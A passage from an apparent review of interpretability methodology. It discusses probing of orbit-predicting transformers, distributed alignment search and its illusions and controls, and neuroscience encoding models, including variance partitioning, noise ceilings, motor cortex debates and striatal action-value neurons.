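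Liu and colleagues first examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released. It divides each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represents each interval with a list of 768 numbers. These lists start out random, so the transformer has to learn from data which intervals are neighbours. A linear regression from the learned lists to the true coordinate reached an R² of about 0.86. If the regression was fitted and scored on the same intervals, even random lists would reach about 0.11. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map can't calculate distances, and so can't calculate forces. They concede that the map could be stored nonlinearly, and the accuracy of the transformer's predictions suggests that it has precise positions in some form.

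They then trained their own, simpler transformers on orbits of 100 positions around a fixed sun, with coordinates given directly as numbers. They added noise to the earlier positions during training to keep small errors from building up. The important variable was the context length, the number of recent positions the network could use. Predicting the next position with Newton's law takes only two, because together they give the planet's position and velocity.

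They trained linear probes for the force and its horizontal and vertical components, and for four numbers that describe the ellipse: half its length (a), half its width (b), and the two components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. This vector points from the sun toward the planet's closest approach and is longer for more elongated orbits. The table gives approximate R² values from the best layer.

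| Probe target | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The force is the better target for one network and the ellipse for the other, with a gradual shift between the two at intermediate context lengths. The networks with longer contexts also made better long-range predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

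The reversal is better evidence than any of the four scores alone because each network in effect serves as a baseline for the other. If force were simply an easier target than the ellipse, it would score higher in both networks. But even the lower score can be high enough to mislead. A researcher who tested only the three force variables on only the 100-position network would have found an R² of 0.9 and might have announced that the transformer had discovered Newton's law.

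As with the spring, the rival targets contain nearly the same information. Two accurate positions and the time between them are normally enough to determine the whole ellipse, so the short-context network also has access to its shape, though not in a fully linear form. Luck in choosing among targets is unlikely to explain the reversal. Liu and colleagues probed about two dozen quantities, including inverses and squares, and based the main comparison on seven. But the ellipse stays the same throughout an orbit, so each orbit counts as only one case for the targets that describe the ellipse.

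It is less certain that the short-context network encodes force as such. For small time steps, and leaving out the planet's mass, which cancels, Newton's law gives

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + F(t)·Δt²

where r is now the planet's position as a vector. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the force supplies the bend. Any network that predicts accurately from two positions has to produce that bend. If its activations also contain the two positions in linear form, a linear probe can find an approximate force by subtraction, whatever method the network used. Liu and colleagues report no interventions, which could show whether the network computes the force first and uses it to predict the next position.

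Their simulations also can't separate force from distance. The sun has the same mass in every orbit and the units make the strength of the force 1/r², so a probe for force is also a probe for distance. In Vafa and colleagues' data the sun's mass varies from system to system, so the two would differ. Liu and colleagues probed only the first step of that larger transformer, the lists of numbers that represent each coordinate. Probing its later layers for the shape of the ellipse would test an obvious explanation for why it predicts orbits so well and forces so badly.

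## Learned rotations: letting the search run inside the network

Unlike Liu and colleagues' orbit experiments, distributed alignment search (DAS) intervenes on the network as part of the search. The researcher names a variable in advance, and the algorithm looks for a part of the activations where changing that variable changes the output as it should.

A successful intervention is normally stronger evidence than a good probe score. But DAS adjusts the intervention until it succeeds, so its success rate can mislead in the same ways as the best of many probe scores.

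### One swap, step by step

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS and tried it first on the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, each represented by a list of random numbers. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does:

(w = x) = (y = z)

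The researcher first writes down an algorithm that solves the task. The obvious one checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. These results are the algorithm's intermediate variables.

To test the first of them, the researcher takes two inputs, the base and the source, and asks what the algorithm would answer for the base if its left pair had the same result as the source's left pair.

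| Input | Objects | Left pair | Right pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, B, C, C | Different | Same | False |
| Source | D, D, E, F | Same | Different | False |
| Base with the source's left result | – | Same | Same | True |

The algorithm outputs "false" for each input on its own but "true" after the swap, so a network can't match it by repeating its original output for either input.

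The same swap in the network takes four steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations at one layer, h_b for the base and h_s for the source.
2. Multiply both lists by a rotation matrix R, which describes the same activations along new axes.
3. Replace the first k numbers of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
4. Rotate back, put the result into the network in place of h_b, and let the network finish.

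As a formula, the new activations are

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s)

where P₁ keeps the first k numbers and sets the others to zero, and P₀ does the opposite. The swap succeeds if the network now outputs "true". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the success rate over many pairs of inputs:

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps

If "true" and "false" are equally common among the algorithm's answers, guessing gives an IIA of 50 per cent.

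### Why rotate?

Geiger and colleagues explain the rotation with a network that has only two activations. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has to decide whether both are true. It computes

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20° and h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Copying the first input from the source should change the answer to "true". But if we copy h₁, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs "false". Someone who tested individual neurons would conclude that the network doesn't represent the two inputs separately.

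Rotating the activations by −20° recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly. If we swap x₁ and rotate back, the sum becomes 1.88 and the network outputs "true". The network did keep the inputs separate, but along axes that don't line up with its neurons.

### Training the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it by gradient descent. It performs many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's, and adjusts R to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay frozen.

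A rotation of d activations has d(d − 1)/2 adjustable numbers, which is 120 for a layer of 16 activations and 294,528 for a BERT layer of 768, though some of these numbers don't affect the swaps. The researcher also chooses the layer and the size k of the swapped subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes that DAS needs a manual search for k and proposes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns it. The dimensions not assigned to a variable form a leftover subspace, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as activity with no effect on behaviour.

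Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to solve the equality task perfectly on training and test data, then ran DAS with three algorithms. The table shows the IIA for 16-neuron layers and eight-dimensional subspaces.

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left equality only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| The first object, w | 52% | 53% | 51% |

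For both equalities, the best alignment with whole neurons reached only 73 per cent.

These results are the best of three runs, and Geiger and colleagues measured them on the same swaps they had used to train the rotation. This weakness is probably not serious here, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 held-out swaps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) and found a similar pattern for linear maps.

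### Finding the place and finding the variable

DAS locates a variable that the researcher has already chosen. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where". To search for the variable itself, a researcher has to propose several candidate algorithms, run DAS on each and compare the results, as Geiger and colleagues did with three candidates.

An IIA of about 50 per cent for the first object is evidence against the algorithm that stores w for later. But the gap between 100 and 90 per cent isn't evidence against an algorithm that stores only the left equality. Swapping the left equality has the same predicted effect in both algorithms, so a rotation that works for both equalities also works for the left one alone. Gradient descent most likely found a worse rotation in the runs that scored 90 per cent.

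Like Vafa and colleagues' measures, DAS gives the same results under some changes of parameterization. For example, an algorithm can store an agent's heading as an angle or as a sine and cosine. Copying the heading from source to base has the same effect either way, so a given rotation has the same IIA for both versions.

Colour and ownership in Othello are different, because the relation between them depends on whose turn it is. Suppose square D1 holds a black disc in both the base and the source, but white is to move in the base and black in the source. Copying the disc's colour changes nothing. Copying its ownership makes it belong to the player to move, so it becomes white in the base, which can change the legal moves. DAS could therefore compare the two targets directly, as long as the swaps include pairs of positions with different players to move.

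A high IIA also doesn't guarantee that the subspace holds only the named variable. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The proposed algorithm stores whether the first word implies the second, and whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. The IIA was 100 per cent in layer 9.

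They then froze the rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace for the relation between the words, this time to find the identity of a word. The second rotation had an IIA of 97 to 98 per cent. The subspace had seemed to store the relation, but it was close to storing the pair of words, from which later layers could still work out the relation. Swapping both words also swaps the relation, so the first test couldn't distinguish a stored relation from a stored pair of words.

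In the equality task, the same check on the left equality scored 50 or 51 per cent, so that subspace apparently holds the result of the comparison but not the objects being compared. These scores also come from training swaps. A rotation of 768 activations may have fitted some of the words individually, so the BERT result would be more convincing if it were tested on held-out words.

### A map that fits every algorithm

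DAS doesn't have to use a rotation. Any invertible function φ could take its place, as long as the researcher can swap part of φ(h) and then undo φ. This would allow DAS to find variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, without any restriction on φ, a perfect map exists between a network and every algorithm that solves its task. They make five assumptions:

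- One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as is the case for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
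- The network solves the task.

The second assumption may sound demanding, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy it if we ignore rounding.

The proof constructs the map in two stages. The first stage encodes each input as a single number and makes φ store a complete code in every coordinate. The coordinate reserved for the left equality then determines both that equality and everything else about the input.

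The second stage deals with the result of a swap, in which one coordinate contains the source's code and the others contain the base's. No ordinary input produces such a mixture, so we can choose which activations φ⁻¹ returns for it. We choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. For the base (A, B, C, C) and the source (D, D, E, F), any activations that lead to "true" will work. There are always enough of them, because the mixtures are countable, like the inputs, while the suitable activations fill a continuous region.

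The map therefore contains the algorithm's answers as a giant lookup table, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer. This is the causal version of the contrived target T = w·g(z), which fits any network because it is defined using the network itself.

The last assumption is needed because of inputs with no swap, where φ⁻¹ has to return the original activations and the network gives its own answer, right or wrong. Untrained networks fail this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But IIA counts only swaps, and nearly every swap mixes two different inputs, so a map could still score well on a network that can't do the task.

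### High scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested this by replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can compute complicated functions. On the equality task, they trained it on 1,280,000 swaps and tested it on 10,000 others. With the most flexible version, the best of five runs reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on a small untrained network.

Their second task used Pythia, a family of language models. Each prompt introduces two people and ends as one gives something to the other, and the model has to predict the recipient's name. After "Anna and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

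Of the four model sizes tested, only the two largest learned this task. Yet with nonlinear maps, the IIA was close to perfect for untrained models of every size. For the two smaller sizes, it was lower after full training than before training.

Sutter and colleagues measured all these scores on held-out swaps, so testing on fresh inputs didn't expose the problem. Luck can't explain the scores either. With 10,000 test swaps, an IIA of 80 per cent has a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, so choosing the best of five runs could add very little.

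A likely explanation is that the map learned to do the task. Each training swap comes with the algorithm's answer, so a flexible φ can learn to work out whether the left pair matches and store the result in the correct coordinate. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can compare the swapped-in result with the result for the right pair and return activations that lead to the correct answer. Such a map works on new inputs because it has learned a general rule, so a sealed test set can't show that the rule belongs to the map rather than to the network.

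An IIA well above the network's own accuracy is one warning sign. If the network does the task better with a variable swapped in than without the intervention, the map is probably performing part of the computation itself.

A failed search on an untrained network is also weak evidence, because training the map for longer might succeed. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map for the smallest untrained Pythia model, progress stalled between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps, and then the error dropped suddenly. Someone who stopped at 5,000 steps might have reported that the untrained baseline had passed the check.

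### New names

The training and test sentences for Pythia differed but shared many names. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with separate sets of names for training and testing.

| Model and map | Shared names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, nonlinear map | Near-perfect IIA | No alignment found |
| Trained, nonlinear map | Near-perfect IIA | Perfect IIA |
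| Trained, linear map | Nearly perfect IIA | Fairly high IIA |

The held-out condition distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which the held-out examples had not done. The map apparently depended on particular names in the untrained model, but in the trained model it used something that carried over to other names.

This result doesn't show that testing on new names is enough for other tasks. The objects in the equality task are random lists of numbers, so practically every object in a test swap was new, yet the untrained network still scored over 80 per cent. Testing on new names can detect a map that has memorized names, but not one that has learned how to compare any two objects.

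### Are linear maps safe?

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on the trained equality network, even the nonlinear map stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy for the algorithm that stores the first object. It fitted more than 99 per cent of the training swaps when given only 1,000, but no more than 55 per cent when given all 1,280,000. A perfect map may exist here too, but the reversible network apparently wasn't large enough to represent it.

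The stronger defence of DAS is that the IIA of linear maps depended much more on whether the model had learned the task. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and became nearly perfect only at the end of training, while the IIA of a nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout. Maps with one or two layers worked only once the model was partly trained. The simplest map that succeeds may therefore be more informative than the highest IIA, just as description length can separate two probes with equal accuracy.

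Linear maps also preserve differences between algorithms. In another task, the input consists of three pairs of objects. Let a, b and c record whether the first, second and third pairs match. The correct answer is

(a and b) or (b and c)

which is the same as

b and (a or c)

The two expressions agree on every input, but they suggest different intermediate variables. With linear maps, the second algorithm had the higher IIA in the trained network, and the first algorithm's IIA was close to 50 per cent in the later layers. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms had almost perfect IIA in nearly every layer. A researcher using DAS to choose between them would have clearly preferred the second with linear maps, but would have had little reason to prefer either with nonlinear maps.

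But linear maps can have the same problem. Geiger and colleagues had already run DAS on untrained networks with 16 input numbers. The IIA stayed at chance when the layers were small, but rose when they had orders of magnitude more neurons than inputs. They took this as evidence that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure. That is reassuring for small networks, but large language models also have very wide layers. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, and suggest that these maps may also be learning part of the task.

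Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Every algorithm fits if researchers allow any map, but if they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network encodes in other ways. There is evidence that some recurrent networks store sequences nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. They lean towards linear representations because the linear results followed training so closely, but say they can't justify this intuition formally. They advise deciding case by case and using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding.

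The dilemma is less severe for a target search, because the researcher can compare targets without knowing the ideal map. It is enough to give every target the same map and check whether the ranking changes on an untrained network. The comparison may still rank a variable too low if the network encodes it nonlinearly.

### A swap through a dormant pathway

Even a rotation that works on new inputs may work for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda, 2024) describes an "interpretability illusion" in which swapping a subspace changes the output through a normally inactive pathway.

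A network with three activations is enough to show how this can happen. Let v be either −1 or +1, and suppose the network should output the sign of v.

- Activation a always equals v, but later layers ignore it.
- Activation b is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed.
- Activation c always equals v, and the network uses it to produce the answer.

The output is the sign of c + 2b. The correct place for v is c, but a subspace halfway between a and b works equally well.

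| Activations | a | b | c | c + 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after swapping c | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after swapping the direction between a and b | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The last swap works because the source and base differ in a, and moving along the diagonal direction turns half of that difference into a change in b. Both swaps have an IIA of 100 per cent, and so does the reverse swap from +1 to −1. If c were outside the layer that DAS was searching, DAS could find only the misleading direction.

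Further interventions can distinguish the two. Swapping a or b alone has no effect, because later layers don't use a, and b is the same in both inputs. Fixing both a and b at their averages leaves every ordinary answer unchanged, while fixing c at its average makes the answer impossible to recover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the general problem as overdetermination, in which several pathways could each produce the same behaviour, and recommends more targeted interventions of this kind.

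According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the illusion may come from particular ways of evaluating the swaps and isn't a basic flaw in the method. Wu and colleagues also argued that whether it counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Geiger co-authored both papers, so the dispute was not really between opposing groups.

The three-activation example supports part of the reply. If a cause is anything that reliably changes the output when someone manipulates it, the diagonal direction is a cause. But it poorly describes how the network produces its ordinary answers, which is what most researchers running DAS want to know. The assumptions that Lin and Liu want authors to disclose cover both problems. They include that gradient descent has found a real alignment, not an artefact, and that a swap doesn't activate a dormant parallel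 circuit.

The illusion has a limited effect on the choice of target. In the example, the activations contain v, and the network uses v, though somewhere else. The danger is greater if a contains only a correlate of v. Swaps along the diagonal would then succeed whenever the correlate and v agree, and a researcher could identify the wrong variable as well as the wrong place.

### Control tasks for DAS

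Researchers can measure how much a learned map itself contributes to a result, as they do for probes. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark for interpreting language models, applies Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal methods. Sutter and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that such methods sometimes beat chance on random models.

A control for the sentences about giving could assign a random label, 0 or 1, to every pair of names. The control algorithm stores this label, compares it with the label of the names in the sentence, and outputs the correct recipient if they match and the other person if they don't. On ordinary sentences the labels always match, so the algorithm solves the task perfectly. If the stored label is replaced with one from a sentence whose names have a different label, the algorithm should output the wrong person.

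Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to compute this label, so if DAS still reaches a high IIA, the map must have learned which names go with which label. Subtracting this IIA from the IIA for the real variable gives a measure like selectivity. The control's IIA should fall to chance on names that weren't used to train the map, so the control is most useful when the training and test sentences share names.

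An untrained network controls for a different problem, which is that the map could learn the real task itself. As with probes, both controls need the same full search as the real variable, which for DAS includes the same number of training steps.

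## Brain research: comparing feature spaces by what they predict

Brain researchers have mostly chosen between rival descriptions by checking how well each predicts recorded brain activity, because they can't take part of the activity that one photograph produces and insert it while the person looks at another, as DAS does in a network. They have done this for decades, often with small, noisy datasets, and some of their mistakes are useful warnings for anyone searching for a probe target.

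An encoding model predicts neural activity from features of what a person or animal sees, hears or does. A decoding model predicts those features from the activity, as a probe does. *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* describes decoding as measuring what information is present in the activity, and encoding as measuring how the activity represents it.

In brain imaging, the usual encoding model is

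y ≈ Xb

where y lists one voxel's response to each image, X has a row for each image and a column for each feature, and b contains the weights. The columns of X together form a feature space. Researchers fit separate weights for every voxel. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, explain that the model is usually linear for much the same reason as a probe. A more flexible one could work out the meaning of a picture from its pixels, and so predict activity from pixels even in a region that encodes meaning.

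In a 2011 review, *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, Thomas Naselaris and colleagues argued that an encoding model can in principle describe everything a brain region represents, while a decoding model gives only a partial description. Decoding faces perfectly from a region's activity, for example, doesn't show what else the region responds to.

Encoding models also make it easier to compare rival features. A probe for an agent's heading and a probe for its distance from the goal predict different variables, so both can have an R² of 0.9, and neither score limits the other. Two encoding models, however, predict the same recorded activity. If heading accounts for 80 per cent of a voxel's variance, all other features together can add at most 20 per cent. Researchers can also put both feature spaces into one regression and measure how much variance each explains beyond the other.

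### Dividing up the explained variance

Suppose feature space A predicts a voxel's responses to new images with an R² of 0.30, and feature space B with an R² of 0.25. Together, in one regression, they reach 0.35. Variance partitioning divides this total as follows:

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to A | 0.35 − 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Unique to B | 0.35 − 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Shared | 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.35 | 0.20 |

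A has the higher separate score, but the partition shows that B could account for two-thirds of what A explains. Because A's and B's features vary together, the shared part is consistent with the voxel responding only to A's features, only to B's, or to something unmeasured that varies with both.

The variance that a feature uniquely explains is better evidence, but it can mislead if researchers measure features inaccurately. Suppose a voxel responds only to distance, d. Feature A is an imprecise rating of distance, and feature B is another feature that correlates with distance. If each equals d plus independent noise that has the same variance as d, each has an R² of 0.50. Together they reach 0.67, because averaging them cancels some of the noise. B then explains a unique 17 per cent of the variance, even though the voxel responds only to distance.

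The shared part can be negative. Suppose a voxel responds to the brightness of a lamp. A measures the light from the lamp plus the background light, and B measures the background light alone. If the two sources vary independently and have equal variance, A has an R² of 0.5 and B has an R² of 0, so someone who tested each feature space only on its own would discard B. But subtracting B from A gives the brightness of the lamp exactly, so together they have an R² of 1, and the shared part is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5.

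### How much there is to explain

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect encoding model can't reach an R² of 1. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model can be expected to reach. Researchers estimate it by showing the same image several times, because the stimulus can explain only the part of the response that repeats.

If S is the variance of the repeatable part, N the variance of the noise in one presentation, and k the number of presentations averaged, the ceiling is

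γ = S / (S + N/k)

For a voxel with nine times as much noise as signal, the ceiling on R² is 0.10 for a single presentation and 0.57 for an average of twelve. A model with an R² of 0.30 on those averages explains 0.30/0.57, or about 53 per cent, of the variance that any model could explain. This assumes that the underlying response to an image doesn't change over repetitions, for instance because the person gets bored.

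Dividing by a very small ceiling gives absurd results. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, mention a voxel with a ceiling of 0.0001 and a correlation of 0.07 between predictions and responses. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 7, so they left out all voxels with a ceiling of 0.04 or less.

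### Three descriptions of a photograph

Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant compared three explanations of why certain brain areas respond strongly to pictures of places. The areas might be responding to simple visual patterns, to distance, or to the kinds of objects in view. Earlier experiments had supported all three explanations, but each experiment had used pictures chosen to vary mainly in the feature it was testing.

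Four people looked at 1,386 photographs of natural scenes, for just under five hours each in the scanner. The researchers used 1,260 of the photographs, shown twice each, to fit the models. They kept the other 126 for testing and showed them twelve times each. They described every photograph in three ways:

| Feature space | Columns | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier power | 9 | Amount of fine and coarse detail at four orientations, plus a total |
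| Subjective distance | 5 | Whether the main content is under 2, 4, 20 or 100 feet away, or farther |
| Object categories | 19 | Presence of items such as sky, furniture, buildings, fish or a few people |

Three people rated the distances, and their ratings agreed well, with correlations of about 0.85. To test whether one model predicted better than another, the researchers shuffled the features among the images 10,000 times and repeated the whole analysis each time.

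They also included two better-understood areas as a check. These were V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and the fusiform face area.

| Area | Best predictions | Feature spaces with unique variance |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Fourier power | Fourier power |
| Fusiform face area | Object categories | Object categories |
| Parahippocampal place area | Object categories | Object categories |
| Occipital place area | Object categories | Object categories |
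| Retrosplenial complex | Object categories and distance, not reliably different | Object categories |

Lescroart and colleagues don't name a best model for the scene areas (the last three rows), although the object category model appears to do best there. Most of the variance that any of the three models explained in these areas was shared by all three, and the category model's lead varied from person to person. The small part that only the category model explained may also be due to inaccurate measurement, as described above, because five rough steps of distance leave out a good deal of distance information that labels like "furniture" or "sky" could supply.

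Features from different feature spaces were only weakly correlated, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11. To find out how such weak correlations could produce so much shared variance, Lescroart and colleagues simulated 761 voxels twice. In the first simulation, the features had largely random weights, and each model explained unique variance. The second simulation used the weights measured in the scene areas, and most of the variance was shared. The scene areas responded most to features that tend to occur together in photographs, such as distant content, sky, buildings and fine horizontal detail.

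Testing on new photographs did not solve this problem, because the 126 test images came from the same collection and had the same correlations. For example, the category model's weights suggest that V1 responds strongly to fruit and vegetables. But about half of the fruit and vegetable pictures were extreme close-ups, and Lescroart and colleagues suspect that V1 was responding to their visual detail.

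They also examined the pictures from two earlier studies that had argued for distance or scene size as the encoded feature, and found that distance and Fourier power were correlated there too. They recommend new sets of natural photographs in which the features vary more independently. They advise against filtering the unwanted feature out of existing photographs because the visual system is nonlinear and can internally recreate some of what the filter removed.

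### A separate penalty for each feature space

Lescroart and colleagues could use ordinary least squares because they had 33 columns and 1,260 images. Many feature spaces are much larger. A description of words may have a thousand columns, and ordinary least squares with that many would fit noise. The usual remedy, ridge regression, adds a penalty λ‖b‖² for large weights. But one penalty rarely suits several feature spaces. A λ large enough to control the thousand columns may suppress useful information in a space with only five.

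Banded ridge regression gives each feature space its own penalty. It chooses the weights that minimize

‖y − ΣXᵢbᵢ‖² + Σλᵢ‖bᵢ‖²

where i numbers the feature spaces, and it picks each λᵢ by cross-validation. For a standardized column that is uncorrelated with all the others, the penalty multiplies the least-squares weight by n/(n + λ), where n is the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, a λ of 10 leaves 99 per cent of the weight, and a λ of 99,000 leaves 1 per cent. The method can therefore drop a whole feature space by giving it a very large penalty. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* uses it to combine feature spaces that differ in size, units and predictive power.

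Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe an example from their laboratory, in which people watched films. One feature space described movement in the picture, and the other described its objects and actions. On its own, the object and action space predicted activity in low-level visual areas, so someone could have concluded that these areas represent meaning. When banded ridge regression fitted both spaces together, it used only movement in the low-level areas, only objects and actions in areas that respond to meaning, and both elsewhere.

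This helps with correlated features, but it relies on one space predicting better than the other. If two feature spaces are identical, the method can't distinguish them, and small details of the computation may determine which one the prediction is attributed to.

Variance partitioning also becomes impractical as the number of feature spaces grows, because m spaces have 2ᵐ − 1 parts. Two spaces have three parts, and the 22 that Dupré la Tour and colleagues used for another set of films would have 4,194,303. They instead split the joint prediction ŷ into a contribution ŷᵢ from each space, and define the variance explained by space i as

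Σŷᵢ(2y − ŷ) / Σy²

with y centred on zero. These values add up to the R² of the joint model. They can also be hard to interpret. Let u and v be two uncorrelated signals of equal variance, and suppose a voxel's activity is v. The features u − v and −u + 2v add up to v, so together they predict it perfectly. Their shares of the explained variance are −100 and 200 per cent.

### Direction, force or muscles

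The motor cortex, which sends commands towards the spinal cord, has been the subject of a dispute over parameterization since the 1960s. Edward Evarts trained monkeys to move a handle while weights opposed or assisted them, and reported in 1968 that many motor cortex neurons followed the force more closely than the movement. In 1982 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded neurons while monkeys moved a hand from a central point in eight directions. They found that the firing rates of many neurons fitted a simple curve,

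f(θ) = c + k·cos(θ − θ₀)

where θ is the direction of the movement and θ₀ is the neuron's preferred direction. They could later reconstruct the direction of a movement by combining many such neurons, and direction became a popular answer to what the motor cortex encodes.

In 1988 Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi pointed out that neurons concerned with muscles would produce the same curve. Let the length of a muscle be any smooth function of where the hand is. For a small movement of size s in direction θ, the length changes by approximately

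s·‖g‖·cos(θ − θ_g)

where g is the gradient of the length, and θ_g the direction in which it increases fastest. This is again a cosine of the movement's direction. It holds for every muscle and for every weighted sum of muscles, so a good fit to direction was to be expected under both accounts. The problem resembles that of a target that would succeed on almost any network.

To separate the accounts, researchers needed situations in which the accounts make different predictions. Shinji Kakei, Donna Hoffman and Peter Strick (1999) had a monkey move its wrist in the same directions with its forearm turned in different ways, so that the same movement in space required different muscles. Of 88 neurons, 28 changed their activity the way muscles do, and 44 followed the direction in space regardless of the muscles used.

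The dispute continued. Emanuel Todorov (2000) used a model to show that neurons that simply activate muscles would also appear to encode direction, speed and other variables. This is because the force a muscle produces depends on its length and speed, and the neurons' commands have to allow for both. Mark Churchland and colleagues argued in 2012 that the activity is easier to understand as the output of a system that generates its own rhythmic patterns than as a code for a list of movement variables. As with the damped spring, the best description may not have been among the candidates being compared.

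### Apparent action-value neurons

A variable can also appear in recordings that have nothing to do with it. Many neuroscientists believed that neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, encode action values, the rewards an animal expects from each available action. A standard model updates the value Q of an action each time the animal chooses it:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

where R is the reward and α the speed of learning. Researchers estimated the values of two actions from an animal's choices and used them to predict how often a neuron fired on each trial. If exactly one of the two values was a significant predictor, they counted the neuron as an action-value neuron. With two independent tests at the 5 per cent level, chance alone should produce 9.5 per cent of these.

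In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) applied the method to neurons recorded in unrelated experiments, pairing the recordings with action values from a simulated learner. The method should have found nothing in these neurons.

| Neurons | Classed as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons that encode an action value | 42% |
| Simulated neurons whose firing rate drifts at random | 42% |
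| Motor cortex of a monkey, unrelated experiment | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats | 23% |

Published studies had found action values in roughly 10 to 40 per cent of striatal neurons, depending on the threshold.

This happens because both quantities change slowly. Action values shift gradually as the animal learns, and firing rates drift for many reasons. Two slow drifts often rise or fall together over a few hundred trials. An ordinary significance test treats each trial as independent, so it greatly overstates the evidence. A correction for the number of neurons, like the one that removed the salmon's active voxels, would still start from p-values that are far too small. More trials don't help either, and with randomly drifting neurons they should make false positives more common, because weaker correlations count as significant when there are more trials.

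Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest comparing how well each neuron's activity fits the action values from its own session with how well it fits those from other sessions, which drift in the same way but can't have influenced the neuron. With this test, the share of randomly drifting neurons that passed fell to about the 10 per cent expected by chance, while 29 per cent of simulated action-value neurons still passed. They also reanalysed recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. At a stricter threshold of 1 per cent, the usual regression classed 32 per cent of neurons as action-value neurons, while the new test classed 3.6 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent expected by chance.

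They also describe a second problem, which would remain even if the firing rates didn't drift. They simulated an animal that adjusts its probability of choosing each action directly, without computing action values, and neurons that encode this probability. The usual method classed 38 per cent of these neurons as action-value neurons. The probability of choosing an action rises with that action's estimated value and falls with the other's, so the neurons' firing correlates with both values. But the recordings are noisy, so often only one of the two correlations reaches significance. Researchers then treated the other's failure to reach significance as if it showed that there was no correlation.

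Action values may still exist in the striatum. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021) argues that they do. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons. Such an intervention is better evidence than a correlation in ordinary behaviour. But the experimenters still estimated the values with the same type of learning model and matched them to firing rates, so the result also depends on how well the analysis deals with slow drift.

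### Language models as feature spaces

Researchers can also use a language model's activations as a feature space. They give the model the same text that people read or hear, and predict the people's brain activity from the activations. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models. The best, GPT2-XL, accounted for 100 per cent of the variance up to the noise ceiling in one dataset. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain's language system works by prediction.

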